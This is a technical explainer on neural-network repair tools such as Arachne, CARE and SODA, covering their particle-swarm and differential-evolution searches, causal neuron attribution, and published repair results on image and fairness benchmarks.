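Stability results that Bonyadi and Michalewicz review show why this matters. With an inertia of 0.73, a particle's average position settles if the maximum pulls add up to less than 6.92, and the printed settings add up to 5.98. The spread around that average settles only if each pull is below about 1.67. The standard value of 1.5 meets this limit but the printed value of 2.99 does not, so the particles should swing more and more widely instead of closing in. These limits come from a simplified model in which the best positions stay fixed, but experiments without that assumption agree with them.

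The 2019 version also limits the velocity, which keeps the swings from growing forever. The upper limit is five times the range of the layer's weights, whereas the rule of thumb in the survey by Poli and colleagues is the range of each variable. The lower limit is a fifth of the range. If the program applies this minimum to the size of every step, then in a layer whose weights run from −0.5 to 0.5, each particle has to change each weight by at least 0.2 every time, so the swarm could never make fine adjustments.

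The tool may still work despite this, because PSO returns the best position any particle has visited, even if the swarm never settles there. But the 2019 results may come more from wide sampling than from gradual refinement. If the code used 2.05 for each pull and the paper misprinted the value, the excessive swings would disappear, but the minimum step would remain.

### How differential evolution makes a candidate

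DE has no velocities and no memory of past positions. For each candidate in the population, called the target, it picks three other candidates at random and builds a trial patch from them. For each selected weight *i*, the formula is

vᵢ = x₁,ᵢ + F·(x₂,ᵢ − x₃,ᵢ)

where *x₁*, *x₂* and *x₃* are the three random candidates and *F* scales the difference between two of them. DE applies the formula to each weight with a probability called the crossover rate, and otherwise keeps the target's value. It always changes at least one weight. The trial then replaces the target if its fitness is equal or higher.

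Sohn and colleagues use a population of 100, a crossover rate of 0.7 and a new *F* between 0.5 and 1 in every generation. The crossover rate and the range for *F* are the defaults in the Python library scipy. They chose the population size based on advice that 100 candidates are enough for fewer than 30 values, since Arachne usually selects fewer than 30 weights.

For the same two weights, suppose the target is (1.2, 0.9) and *F* = 0.6. The three random candidates are (1.5, 0.8), (1.4, 0.6) and (0.9, 0.7). For the weight from h₁, the random draw is 0.35, which is below 0.7, so DE computes a new value, 1.5 + 0.6 × (1.4 − 0.9) = 1.8. For the weight from h₂, the draw is 0.91, so the trial keeps the target's value of 0.9.

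The trial patch (1.8, 0.9) corrects the faded sign but breaks sign 6. With α = 10, its fitness is 18.3 and the target's is 14.3, so it replaces the target. With α = 1, the two would be nearly equal at 5.03, because the correction and the breakage nearly cancel out.

DE bases its steps on the differences between candidates, so the step size adjusts automatically. The steps are large while the population is spread out, which lets DE search a wide area, and they shrink as the candidates gather in one region.

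Arachne's published pseudocode has a plus sign where the formula has a minus, so it adds *F* times the sum of the two candidates. In the example, this would give 1.5 + 0.6 × (1.4 + 0.9) = 2.88 for the weight from h₁, and the patch would break sign 5 as well. The steps would also never shrink, because even if all the candidates were identical, a trial would multiply every weight it changed by 1 + 2*F*, which is between 2 and 3. The paper's equation and written explanation both use the difference, so the plus sign is almost certainly a misprint, but anyone who copies the pseudocode will get a much worse search.

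### Where the search starts

The published settings of the three tools compare as follows:

| | Arachne 2019 | CARE | Arachne 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | PSO | PSO | DE |
| Candidates | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| Maximum rounds | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Starting values | random, from the layer's distribution | the original weights | random, from the layer's distribution |
| Starting velocity | zero | zero | none |
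| Early stop | 10 rounds without improvement | the same, or property satisfied | 10 rounds without improvement |

CARE's starting rule can't be complete as written. In PSO generally, a particle's best position at the start is where it begins, as Bonyadi and Michalewicz confirm. If every particle begins at the original weights, each particle's best position and the swarm's best position are therefore the same point. Both differences in the velocity rule are then zero, and so is the velocity. No particle ever moves, and the search returns the original network after ten rounds without improvement.

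CARE's reported results show that its networks do change, so the program must introduce some variation that the paper doesn't describe. Someone rebuilding CARE from the paper alone would have to add it, for example by randomly shifting each particle's starting position slightly. Zero starting velocities are harmless when the positions differ, as they do in the 2019 version of Arachne. The GitHub repository *care* by sunbingsmu contains the implementation for backdoor and safety repair and refers users to another project, Socrates, for fairness repair.

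Both versions of Arachne draw the starting values from a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation of the layer's weights. Sohn and colleagues justify this by the benefit of searching near the original weights, but the draws centre on the layer's mean, which may be far from a selected weight's original value. Neither description includes the unmodified network among the candidates.

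The output layer of the toy network has the weights 1, 0, 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The chance that a random draw lands within 0.1 of an original value of 1 is about 10%. With two such weights, about one candidate in a hundred would start close to the original network. With ten, only about one in 14 billion would, so the search begins with 100 networks whose selected weights are more or less arbitrary, and it has to recover the lost behaviour while it looks for the repair.

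The best patch that DE finds can therefore have a lower fitness than the original network. Including the original weights among the 100 starting candidates would prevent this.

### What the search ensures

DE replaces a candidate only with one that scores at least as well, so no member of the population, including the best, can get worse from one generation to the next. In PSO, particles often move to worse positions, but the recorded best positions never get worse.

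This guarantee covers only the fitness on the repair data. With α = 10, the fitness can rise in every generation while the number of broken inputs also rises.

The search does not always find a patch. In 2019, Sohn and colleagues gave Arachne a single misclassified training image in each of 30 attempts. It corrected the image in 20% of attempts on Fashion-MNIST, 37% on CIFAR-10 and 63% on German traffic signs. They had stopped training these networks early, which should have made the errors easier to repair. When CARE's procedure fails, it outputs the message "Not able to repair the network!", whereas Arachne's 2022 pseudocode returns the best candidate even if that candidate corrects nothing.

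Even when the search finds a patch, another may have a higher fitness. In the toy network, suppose the search can change only the weight from h₁ to the stop score, using the 2022 fitness with α = 10. The fitness climbs to about 18.2 as the weight approaches 3, then drops to 17.8 when the patch breaks sign 5. It reaches 22.5 at a weight of 11, where the patch corrects both misread signs. Candidates drawn from the layer's distribution would almost all start below 2, and a population that gathers just under 3 could easily stop there. A user might prefer that outcome, because the higher-scoring patch breaks both of the speed-limit signs that have any noticeable red.

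The word "convergence" can obscure this limit. Bonyadi and Michalewicz distinguish convergence to a point, where the particles stop moving, from convergence to a local optimum, a point with no better point nearby. A stable choice of inertia and pulls ensures that the particles stop moving, but not that they stop at a local optimum. Bonyadi and Michalewicz list this among the known limitations of standard PSO.

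The stopping rules also favour a quick answer. Arachne could test about 10,000 candidates in a full run. In the 2022 CIFAR-10 experiment, each test covered some 7,500 images, so a full run would need about 76 million classifications. Stopping after ten rounds without progress avoids many of these, but the search might stop on a plateau just before the next round would have found an improvement.

CARE is also supposed to stop as soon as the network satisfies the property, without looking for a patch that reduces accuracy less. In the running example of Sun and colleagues, a network predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and the aim is to bring the gap between women and men in favourable predictions below 1%. The search ended in round 17 because the last ten rounds had brought no improvement. By then the gap had fallen from 1.3% to 0.7%, and accuracy from 88% to 86%. If the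 best patch met the target and had been found ten rounds earlier, the search should have stopped then, so the program may not follow the printed procedure exactly.

Two runs on the same network and data can produce different patches, since the starting values and every later step depend on random numbers. Sohn and colleagues repeated their main experiments 30 times for this reason, and Sun and colleagues averaged five runs wherever chance affected the results. Fixing the random seed, the number from which a program generates its random draws, makes a run repeatable on the same software and hardware, but another seed might have led to a patch that corrects more inputs or breaks fewer.

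## How does causality-based repair decide which neurons are to blame?

CARE selects whole neurons for repair by experiment. It forces one hidden neuron to a fixed value, runs the network on many inputs and measures how badly the network behaves. Sun and colleagues call this score the neuron's causal attribution. After scoring every hidden neuron, CARE ranks them and passes the top 10% to the particle swarm.

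### Holding one neuron fixed

Sun and colleagues use the example of a drug to explain the difference between observing and intervening. Age affects which patients take the drug, and younger patients also tend to recover faster. Comparing patients who took the drug with those who did not would therefore mix the drug's effect with the effect of age. An experimenter avoids this by deciding who takes the drug regardless of age. In causal inference, such an intervention is written as do(x = 1).

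The same notation works for a neural network if we treat it as a structural causal model, in which each variable is computed by a function from other variables and outside influences. The variables are the neurons, the functions are their formulas, and the outside influences determine the network's input. The intervention do(x = β) replaces the formula of neuron *x* with the constant β, while the rest of the network computes as usual.

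The causal attribution of the neuron is then

E[y | do(x = β)]

where *y* measures the misbehaviour on one input and E is the average over inputs. CARE estimates it by sampling inputs, holding the neuron at β for all of them and averaging *y*. The measure depends on the property that the user wants:

| Property | What *y* measures |
|---|---|
| Fairness | Difference in the favourable label's prediction value between two people who differ only in a protected feature, such as gender |
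| No backdoor | Prediction value of the attacker's label |
| Safety | Prediction value of the desirable label |

Under the safety measure, a high value for the desirable label is bad. This suits the aircraft collision-avoidance networks that Sun and colleagues tested, which advise the manoeuvre with the lowest score. For an ordinary classifier, where a high value for the desirable label is normally good, the user would have to reverse the measure.

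The fairness measure compares matched pairs of individuals, but the property to satisfy limits the gap between groups, such as the gap between women's and men's chances of a favourable prediction. If women and men in the data tend to have different jobs, a network can treat every matched pair identically and still favour one group. Sun and colleagues rule this out in their fairness tests by assuming that the input features are independent.

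In the census-income example, CARE generated 12,400 samples and took 120 seconds to score the neurons. A few stood out, such as the 11th neuron in the third hidden layer and the 3rd neuron in the fifth. CARE selected 13 neurons, which is 10% of the network's 139, rounded down.

The figure of 139 fits a network with 13 inputs, two outputs and 124 hidden neurons. Since 12,400 is 100 times 124, CARE probably used 100 samples per hidden neuron. With 100 samples, the standard error of a score is a tenth of the standard deviation of *y*. If *y* had a standard deviation of 0.1, neurons whose true scores differ by less than 0.01 could easily swap ranks. This would hardly affect the few neurons with scores that stand out, but it could decide which others narrowly make the top 13. Using the same 100 inputs for every neuron would cancel much of this error.

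CARE also does not divide its score by the score on positive inputs, as Arachne does. Its *y* measures only the misbehaviour, although Sun and colleagues describe their localisation as targeting the misbehaviour without altering other behaviour. A neuron on which most correct answers depend can therefore rank high, and only the accuracy term in the later search protects those answers.

### Choosing the value β

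The 2022 paper does not explain how CARE chooses β or how it combines the results for different values. *Neural Network Semantic Backdoor Detection and Mitigation* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by the same group, gives a partial answer. It introduces SODA, a tool that removes backdoors triggered by natural features, such as one that makes a network label green cars as frogs. The paper describes an earlier metric, apparently CARE's, as an average over several sampled values of β, and adds that such methods often sample β within the neuron's range of possible values. The exact rule for backdoor and safety repair should be in causal_analysis.py, the script that the *care* repository by sunbingsmu lists for those tasks.

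The choice can reverse the ranking. In the toy network, let *y* be the probability of the speed label, averaged over the two misread stop signs. Without any intervention it is 0.64. Both hidden neurons range from 0 to 2, which gives these scores:

| Neuron held | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁, which supports the stop label | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| h₂, which supports the speed label | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

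At β = 0, h₁ ranks first because it supports the right label, so switching it off increases the error. At the other two values of β, and on average, h₂ ranks first. A tool that always switched neurons off and selected those with the highest scores would wrongly select h₁ here.

Forcing a neuron to a fixed value can also put the network in a state that no real input produces. A sign that is fully red and not at all round gives h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 0. Holding h₂ at 2 on that sign makes both neurons equal 2, a combination no sign can produce. A neuron's effect in such a state may be unrelated to the errors that need repair.

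### A score without a baseline

CARE's idea comes from Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, who used interventions to explain which inputs matter to a network's output. For an input *x* set to α, their causal attribution is

E[y | do(x = α)] − baseline

where *y* is the value of an output neuron. The baseline is the average of the first term over values of α spread evenly across the input's range. An input that makes no difference therefore scores 0 at every value.

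In one experiment, they trained a small network to classify long sequences in which only the first three numbers determine the label. Their method gave the third number a score of zero, which looked like a mistake. They then intervened by replacing each number with random noise in a million test sequences. Replacing the first number changed 1,956 predictions, replacing the second changed nine, and replacing the third changed none. The network had learned to ignore the third number, although integrated gradients, a gradient-based method, had marked it as relevant.

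Sun and colleagues apply the idea to hidden neurons but do not subtract a baseline. If CARE averages its score over β, as the 2024 paper suggests, the score is the same kind of average that Chattopadhyay and colleagues use as their baseline.

Without a baseline, a neuron that has no effect on the output gets a score equal to the network's ordinary misbehaviour (0.64 in the toy network) rather than zero. A third neuron with no effect would therefore rank far above h₁ and just below h₂. Such neurons can fill the top 10% whenever few others raise the misbehaviour.

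For fairness, the printed formula can rank the responsible neuron last. Suppose a network predicts income from the sum 0.3·g + q, where neuron *g* is 1 for men and 0 for women, and neuron *q* combines everything else. The predictions for a man and a woman with the same *q* differ by 0.3. Fixing *g* at the same value for both people reduces this gap to 0, while fixing *q* leaves it at 0.3. Ranking the neurons by these gaps from highest to lowest puts *q* first, although *g* causes all of the bias.

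The choice of inputs raises a similar problem for backdoors. Suppose a backdoor neuron's activation is 0 on clean inputs and 10 on triggered ones, and the prediction value of the attacker's label is a tenth of that activation. Averaged over β from 0 to 10, the neuron scores 0.5 on both clean and triggered inputs. A neuron with no effect on the label scores 0 on clean inputs and 1 on triggered ones. CARE therefore ranks the backdoor neuron above the neuron with no effect if it samples clean inputs, but below it if it samples triggered inputs. Sun and colleagues allow either kind of input.

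The published algorithm says only to sort the scores and take the top 10%. CARE did reduce unfairness and backdoor success in its tests, so the program may handle these cases in some way that the paper leaves out. Anyone rebuilding it should compare each score with the network's misbehaviour without an intervention. SODA does this, using the formula

|E[y] − E[y | do(x = x′)]|, with x′ = ax + b

where *y* is now the score of one class. In the experiments *a* and *b* were both 1, so SODA simply adds 1 to the neuron's activation. An idle neuron scores zero, and a single intervention replaces the sampling of β. The added constant also lets SODA test neurons that are inactive on all the available inputs, which matters because a defender may have no images containing the trigger.

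Sun and colleagues checked SODA's scores on 14 backdoored networks. They defined "guilty" neurons as those unusually active on triggered images but not on clean ones, and "benign" neurons as the reverse. Using only clean images, SODA flagged 90.3% of the guilty neurons and 26.7% of the benign ones. Influence estimation, a technique usually applied to training examples, flagged 63.2% of the guilty neurons and 76.4% of the benign ones. SODA's interventions therefore recovered information that would otherwise require the trigger. The test does not establish which neurons caused the misclassification, because it defines guilt by a neuron's activity rather than its effect on the output.

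### Do gradients show only correlation?

When a network's output depends only on its input and weights, the derivative of the output with respect to a neuron is the effect of forcing a very small change in that neuron, divided by the size of the change. Chattopadhyay and colleagues define an individual causal effect as the output with an intervention minus the output without it, and show that a gradient is the limiting case of a tiny intervention. In 2022, Sun and colleagues justified their interventions by arguing that gradient-based methods rely on statistical correlations, but that is not right for such a network.

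For the faded stop sign in the toy network, h₂ is 0.7 and the probability of the speed label is 0.574. Forcing h₂ to 0.71 raises the probability by 0.0024, as the derivative of 0.24 predicts. Forcing h₂ to 2 raises it by 0.26, but the derivative predicts 0.32. The gradient and the intervention both measure causal effects, but the gradient is accurate only for small changes.

The discrepancy can be much larger. If a neuron *z* affects the output only through max(0, *z* − 3), the gradient at *z* = 1 is zero, but forcing *z* to 5 raises the output by 2. Since a repair may change weights considerably, a large intervention can reveal useful neurons that the gradient misses.

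CARE also averages over many inputs, whereas a gradient is computed for one input at a time, though a tool could average gradients too. Chattopadhyay and colleagues consider the function y = ab and compare the inputs (3, 5) and (3, 100), with (2, 2) as the baseline. Integrated gradients give *a* a score of about 3.5 for the first input and 51 for the second, although *a* is 3 in both. They call this misleading, but raising *a* by 1 does change *y* by 5 for the first input and by 100 for the second. Whether to average therefore depends on what the developer is trying to fix. Correcting one misread sign requires knowing the effect on that sign, while an average is more useful for removing a bias that affects thousands of people.

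The criticism that a method finds only correlation applies more to DeepFault, which ranks neurons without changing any of them. A neuron it ranks as suspicious could be active only because some feature of the image activates it and separately causes the failure.

Near the output, interventions and gradients can give exactly the same result. SODA examines the last dense layer, in which every neuron connects to every neuron of the previous layer. If the class scores are weighted sums of the activations it examines, adding 1 to a neuron's activation changes each score by the connecting weight, which is also the gradient. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, the neurons that CARE selected generally led to better repairs than those selected using gradients, but this cannot show that CARE measures causes while gradients measure correlations.

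### When two neurons each suffice

Testing neurons one at a time can miss causes. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, warns that this happens in cases of overdetermination, where several causes are each sufficient for the same effect. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) gives the usual definition of overdetermination, in which causes contribute to an effect without being necessary for it.

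Suppose a backdoored network has two neurons, *a* and *b*, that are both 0 on clean inputs and both 1 when the trigger is present. Let the misbehaviour be y = 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b), so that either neuron alone is enough to produce the attacker's label:

| Intervention | *y* on triggered inputs | *y* on clean inputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| *a* held at 0 | 1 | 0 |
| *b* held at 0 | 1 | 0 |
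| Both held at 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *a* held at 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *b* held at 1 | 1 | 1 |

Switching off either neuron alone has no effect, so a method that only switches off neurons one at a time would blame neither. Repairing only one of them would also fail, because the other would still activate the backdoor.

CARE can avoid this problem if it samples clean inputs and includes high values of β, since forcing either neuron to 1 then produces the error. But this approach fails when both neurons must be on to produce the error, as in y = max(0, a + b − 1), because switching on only one has no effect on clean inputs. On triggered inputs, switching either neuron off removes the error. A tool that tests single neurons therefore needs both clean and triggered inputs to cover both cases.

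Computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of causation that handles overdetermination. In simplified form, a neuron's value is a cause of an error if both actually occur and other neurons can be set so that changing the neuron's value removes the error. This setting of the other neurons is called a contingency, and the error must persist under it when the neuron keeps its original value. A final condition excludes unnecessary parts of a cause. For neuron *a*, the contingency is b = 0. The error then occurs when a = 1 and disappears when a = 0, so *a* is a cause, and by the same reasoning so is *b*.

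Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn this yes-or-no verdict into a number. A neuron's degree of responsibility is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that neuron. Each of the two neurons has a responsibility of 1/2, and an idle neuron has 0. If any one of ten neurons is enough to produce the outcome, nine must be off before the tenth matters, so each has a responsibility of 1/10. The paper's example is an election won 11–0, in which five votes must change before any single vote is decisive, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. In a 6–5 result, each winning voter has a responsibility of 1.

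*Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) defines blame as responsibility averaged over the possible situations, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one has live bullets and none of them knows which. That marksman is fully responsible for the death and the others are not responsible at all, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. For a network, the possible situations could be the failing inputs. A neuron with responsibility 1 on six of ten failures, 1/2 on two and 0 on the other two would have a blame of 0.7. Unlike CARE's score, blame would be zero for an idle neuron and would take redundant causes into account.

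A neuron with no responsibility for an error may still need repair. Chockler and Halpern discuss a case in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's rock arrives first. Only Suzy's throw is a cause of the breakage, although Billy's rock would have broken the bottle a moment later. A network could contain a similar backup neuron that an active neuron normally suppresses. The backup would have no responsibility for the error, but switching off the active neuron would activate it, and the error would remain. A successful repair would have to deal with both neurons.

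Counting only the smallest set of changes also discards information. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) gives an example with three participants, in which 1 and 3 are jointly responsible, and so are 2 and 3. All three have a degree of responsibility of 1/2, even though participant 3 belongs to both pairs. The paper instead proposes the Shapley value, which averages each participant's contribution over every order in which the participants can join the group. If no other pair suffices, participant 3 gets 2/3 and the others get 1/6 each. A later repair tool applies Shapley values to neurons.

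Some contingencies are also more plausible than others. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, reviews a refinement that accounts for how normal a situation is. In a network, a similar rule could exclude combinations of activations that no real input produces.

The main obstacle is computing time. Sun and colleagues note in the SODA paper that causality analysis is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case efficiently. CARE tested the census network's 124 hidden neurons in 120 seconds, or about one second each. At that rate, testing all 7,626 pairs would take about two hours, and all 310,124 groups of three about three and a half days. Even with just two possible values per neuron, there are about 10³⁷ contingencies for each neuron. CARE scores neurons individually, which takes time proportional to their number but leaves these combinations untested.

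Mueller also points out that causal dependence does not always carry through a chain. A boulder rolling towards a hiker makes the hiker duck, and ducking saves the hiker's life, but the boulder did not save the hiker. Similarly, an early neuron may affect a later one that affects the output, without affecting the output itself. CARE would give the early neuron no special score. Mueller accepts that this may be enough for editing a model, where the aim is to find the components that change its output, but not for explaining how the model builds its features.

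### Counterfactual repair

Counterfactual Causality-Based Repair (CCBR), a 2024 method by Liu and colleagues, models the network as a counterfactual structural causal model, according to *Causality-Driven Neural Network Repair* (Vares and Johnson, 2025). It traces counterfactuals to find faulty neurons, then adjusts them with an optimiser called NSGA-III.

An interventional question is about what will happen if we make a change, such as whether taking aspirin will cure a headache. A counterfactual question is about something that has already happened, such as whether the aspirin stopped this headache. CARE takes the interventional approach, estimating how much misbehaviour to expect from a network when a neuron is set to a certain value. The counterfactual question is whether the network would still have misread a particular sign if the neuron's value had been different.

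The average and counterfactual answers can differ even in the toy network. Holding h₂ at 0.05 corrects both misread signs but makes the network misread signs 5 and 6. The average error rate is 2/6 with or without the intervention, so h₂ appears to have no effect. Counterfactually, however, a lower h₂ would have prevented each of the original failures.

Counterfactuals are easier to test in a neural network than outside computing, where we have to infer the unobserved circumstances of a past event. In a network, we know the input and can rerun it with one neuron changed. CARE already does these runs and then averages the results, so a tool that also kept the individual results could measure both a neuron's average effect and its effect on a particular input. Changing only one neuron at a time would still miss overdetermined errors, which several neurons can each cause on their own.

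NSGA-III is a genetic algorithm that keeps multiple objectives separate, whereas CARE combines misbehaviour and accuracy into one score with a weight α. It sorts candidates into successive Pareto fronts and fills the next generation from the best fronts. When a front has too many candidates, it favours those in sparse regions to preserve a range of compromises. Suppose one patch removes 80% of the misbehaviour and loses one point of accuracy, and another removes 95% and loses four. The algorithm can keep both, but a third patch that removes 75% and loses two points would rank below the first because it is worse on both objectives. The user can then choose among the remaining patches instead of guessing a suitable α beforehand.

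### Limits in practice

Vares and Johnson list two main limits of CARE: the trade-off between removing misbehaviour and keeping accuracy, and the computation needed for the particle swarm search. For CCBR they list computational complexity, reduced accuracy in some cases, and uncertainty about whether it works on larger models and real-world architectures. Their review is short and makes no quantitative comparison, so it does not establish which method is better or how severe these limits are.

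CARE's published timings only partly support the concern about the search. For one aircraft network, scoring the neurons took 7% of the total time, and the search and checks took the rest. But for one of the credit-scoring repairs, scoring took 80%.

The review also warns that causal models can become exponentially more complex as variables are added, and that finding causal relationships in high-dimensional data is difficult. These concerns apply less to CARE. The network's architecture already specifies which neurons influence which, so CARE does not have to discover this. Complexity grows exponentially only when a tool considers combinations of neurons.

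The review also criticizes the lack of standard benchmarks. Without them, a developer cannot tell whether a high-scoring neuron is responsible for the error or just a convenient place to suppress it.

The results also depend on decisions users make before any intervention. *VeRe Verification Guided Synthesis for Repairing Deep Neural Networks* (2024) argues that both gradient-based and causality-based localisation rely heavily on the quality of the failing examples and on rules of thumb for choosing layers or neurons. In CARE's backdoor experiments on image networks, for example, Sun and colleagues examined only the dense layers, because the convolutional layers before them tend to detect local features such as edges and textures. CARE would therefore not have tested a neuron in a convolutional layer, even if a backdoor depended on it.

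## How many errors do these tools fix, and what do they break?

In experiments published in 2022, Arachne corrected about one in ten errors when given a random mixture, and usually more than half when the errors were all of one kind. When it targeted one kind of error, however, gains in one class came with losses of similar size in another. CARE, published the same year, reduced unfairness in all six test cases and almost eliminated three backdoors, but the backdoor tests used the same images that had guided the search.

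### Random errors

Sohn and colleagues tested the 2022 version of Arachne on three fully trained image classifiers. In each of 30 runs they drew a random tenth of the network's test errors as negative inputs, and used all the correctly classified test images as positive inputs. These are the averages:

| Dataset | Errors given | Repaired, of those given | Repaired, of all test errors | Positive inputs broken | Net change in correct images |
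|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 277 | 10.8% | 7.4% | 3.1% | −14.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 107 | 8.7% | 4.2% | 0.7% | −17.2 |
| German traffic signs | 125 | 13.0% | 6.9% | 0.7% | +7.5 |

For CIFAR-10, Sohn and colleagues give a break rate of 0.3% in their text but 0.031, or 3.1%, in their results table. The net change shows that the table is right. If 277 errors are a tenth of the total, the network got about 2,770 of the 10,000 test images wrong and 7,230 right. Repairing 7.4% of the errors gains 205 images, and breaking 3.1% of the correct images loses 224. The net loss of 19 matches the reported 14.4, allowing for rounding in the two rates. Breaking only 0.31% would lose 22 images, leaving a net gain of 183.

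The traffic-sign figures seem inconsistent with the network's reported accuracy. If 125 errors are a tenth of the total, the network got about 1,250 of 12,630 test images wrong, an accuracy of 90%. Sohn and colleagues report 97.4% for this network, which would mean only about 330 errors. The net gain of 7.5 images fits the larger error count, so the network in this experiment, the only one of the three that improved, was probably weaker than the one they describe.

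The repair rate over all test errors includes the tenth that Arachne received. Without that tenth, the rate falls to about 7.0% for CIFAR-10, 3.7% for Fashion-MNIST and 6.2% for traffic signs. Arachne therefore fixed some errors it had not seen, but roughly half of the errors it fixed were among those it had received.

The break rates have no such check on unseen images, because the fitness function included every correctly classified test image. The 2019 experiments suggest that break rates can be higher on unseen images. Sohn and colleagues gave Arachne 200 positive images in those experiments, and when it repaired the misclassification of cats as dogs, the break rate on those 200 rounded to zero. On the test set, the same patches broke an average of 98 of about 7,000 correctly classified images, or 1.4%.

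### One type of error at a time

Arachne does much better when the negative inputs have something in common. For this test, Sohn and colleagues split the test images into halves, repaired the network with one half and measured the result on the other. They took the 30 most frequent confusions in each dataset, such as cats labelled as dogs, and ran a separate repair for each. The most frequent confusion in each dataset gave these results:

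| Dataset | Error | Fixed in the half used for repair | Fixed in the unseen half |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | cat labelled as dog | 83% (86 images) | 71% (74 images) |
| Fashion-MNIST | shirt labelled as T-shirt | 75% (49 images) | 59% (38 images) |
| German traffic signs | one sign labelled as another | 53% (9 images) | 47% (8 images) |

Across the ten most frequent confusions in CIFAR-10, Arachne fixed between 51% and 83% of the seen errors and between 47% and 78% of the unseen ones. This is good evidence that the patches also work on new images of the same kind. The traffic-sign results vary widely. Arachne fixed every seen error of one type and none of another, but most types had fewer than 15 examples in each half, so one or two images could change the rate considerably.

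For one pair of traffic signs, the reported repair rate is negative because the patch added one error in the seen half and two in the unseen half. The share of negative inputs corrected cannot fall below zero, so the reported rates must measure the drop in the number of errors of the targeted type. By that measure, if the network used to label a cat as a dog and now labels it as a frog, the repair counts as a success even though the label is still wrong.

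The 2019 version of Arachne achieved less, reducing the number of cats labelled as dogs by 27.5% in the training data and 21.3% in the test data. But it worked from only five misclassified cats, compared with about a hundred in 2022, and could change only the last layer. This version, too, did better when the errors were all of one type. On CIFAR-10, it corrected 49% of the five misclassified images when all were cats labelled as dogs, but 18% when they were a random mixture.

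Those experiments also show that which method does better depends on the standard for success. For birds labelled as deer, Sohn and colleagues found that simple retraining corrected 75% of the five negative images, while Arachne corrected 44%. But by their strict standard, which allows no breakage among the 200 positive images, retraining succeeded in 20% of runs and Arachne in 80%.

### What the neighbouring class loses

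With α, the weight on negative inputs, at its default of 10, the patch for cats labelled as dogs raised the network's accuracy on cats by 40 percentage points and lowered its accuracy on dogs by 37. Sohn and colleagues measured this on unseen images and repeated the repair with smaller values of α:

| Change in accuracy | α = 1 | α = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, cats | +5.7 points | +40 points |
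| CIFAR-10, dogs | −3.8 points | −37 points |
| Fashion-MNIST, shirts | less than 1 point | +18.8 points |
| Fashion-MNIST, T-shirts | less than 1 point | −24.4 points |

CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, so the unseen half contains about 500 cats and 500 dogs. At α = 10 the network therefore recognised about 200 more cats and 185 fewer dogs. The patch removed only 74 of the targeted errors, so the other 126 or so extra cats must previously have been labelled as something else, such as a frog or a deer. This suggests that the patch made the network more likely to output "cat" in general, rather than better at distinguishing cats from dogs.

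Raising α from 1 to 10 let the network correctly classify about 170 more cat images but made it misclassify about 165 more dog images. On Fashion-MNIST, the additional repairs introduced more errors than they fixed. Raising α therefore makes sense only if one kind of mistake is more serious than the other.

### Repairing one error after another

Developers may not find all of a deployed network's errors at once, so they might patch it repeatedly. In 2019, Sohn and colleagues simulated this on a fully trained CIFAR-10 classifier. They collected 20 misclassified test images and tried to repair the errors one by one, each time starting from the network produced by the last successful patch.

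Arachne repaired 15 of the 20, and none of the successful patches broke any of the 200 positive images. Accuracy on the training data fell from 100% to 98.9%. On 5,000 test images not used for repair, it fell from 72.3% to 70.0%, a net loss of about 115 correct classifications, compared with 15 requested corrections.

The patches had very different side effects. The tenth, for a horse that the network had labelled as a car, also corrected more than 30 unseen horses and raised test accuracy by 0.28 points, but it made the network misclassify some deer. The 18th, for a deer labelled as a bird, disrupted many classes and lowered accuracy by 0.64 points, or about 32 images. Both patches kept all 200 positive images correct, so a developer who checked only those images could not have told which patch was harmful.

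### The comparison with Apricot

The 2022 experiments compared Arachne with Apricot, a repair tool that relies on further training. Apricot (Zhang and Chan, 2019) first trains several reduced models, which have the same structure as the original network but learn from only part of its training data. When the original network misclassifies an input, Apricot moves each of its weights towards the average of that weight in the reduced models that classify the input correctly, or away from the models that misclassify it. If a weight is 0.50 and its average in the correct models is 0.62, Apricot raises it. It then trains the adjusted network on the full training data and repeats the process. Zhang and Chan report that this increased the accuracy of five networks by 1.45% on average.

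Sohn and colleagues ran both tools on five networks: three CIFAR-10 classifiers with designs from Apricot's own evaluation, one for Fashion-MNIST and one for traffic signs. They targeted the three most frequent confusions of each network, which makes 15 repairs. On unseen images, Arachne removed 61.3% of the targeted errors on average and Apricot 10.2%. Arachne was also much faster on the most frequent confusion:

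| Network | Arachne | Apricot | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, first | 2 min 6 s | 1 h 50 min | 52 |
| CIFAR-10, second | 6 min 8 s | 2 h 17 min | 22 |
| CIFAR-10, third | 6 min 41 s | 9 h 36 min | 86 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2 min 19 s | 1 h 36 min | 41 |
| German traffic signs | 23 min 19 s | 3 h 30 min | 9 |

Sohn and colleagues modified Apricot for this comparison. They changed it to adjust weights only when it met the targeted kind of error, which should have helped it. They also cut its additional training from 20 passes through the data to five, and stopped it after 100 batches without improvement. These cuts made Apricot faster but may have made it less effective, so Arachne's speed advantage over the full tool is probably larger than the table suggests, and its advantage in repair rate may be smaller. Because Apricot took so long, they ran it only once for each type of error, compared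 with 30 times for Arachne.

Apricot's average is low partly because it changed nothing in two of the CIFAR-10 networks, which account for six of the 15 repairs. Sohn and colleagues suspect that Zhang and Chan started from networks that were not fully trained and so were easier to improve. On Fashion-MNIST and traffic signs, the two tools performed similarly in most cases. The main exception was shirts labelled as T-shirts, where Arachne reduced the errors from 60 to about 20 and Apricot reduced them to 50.

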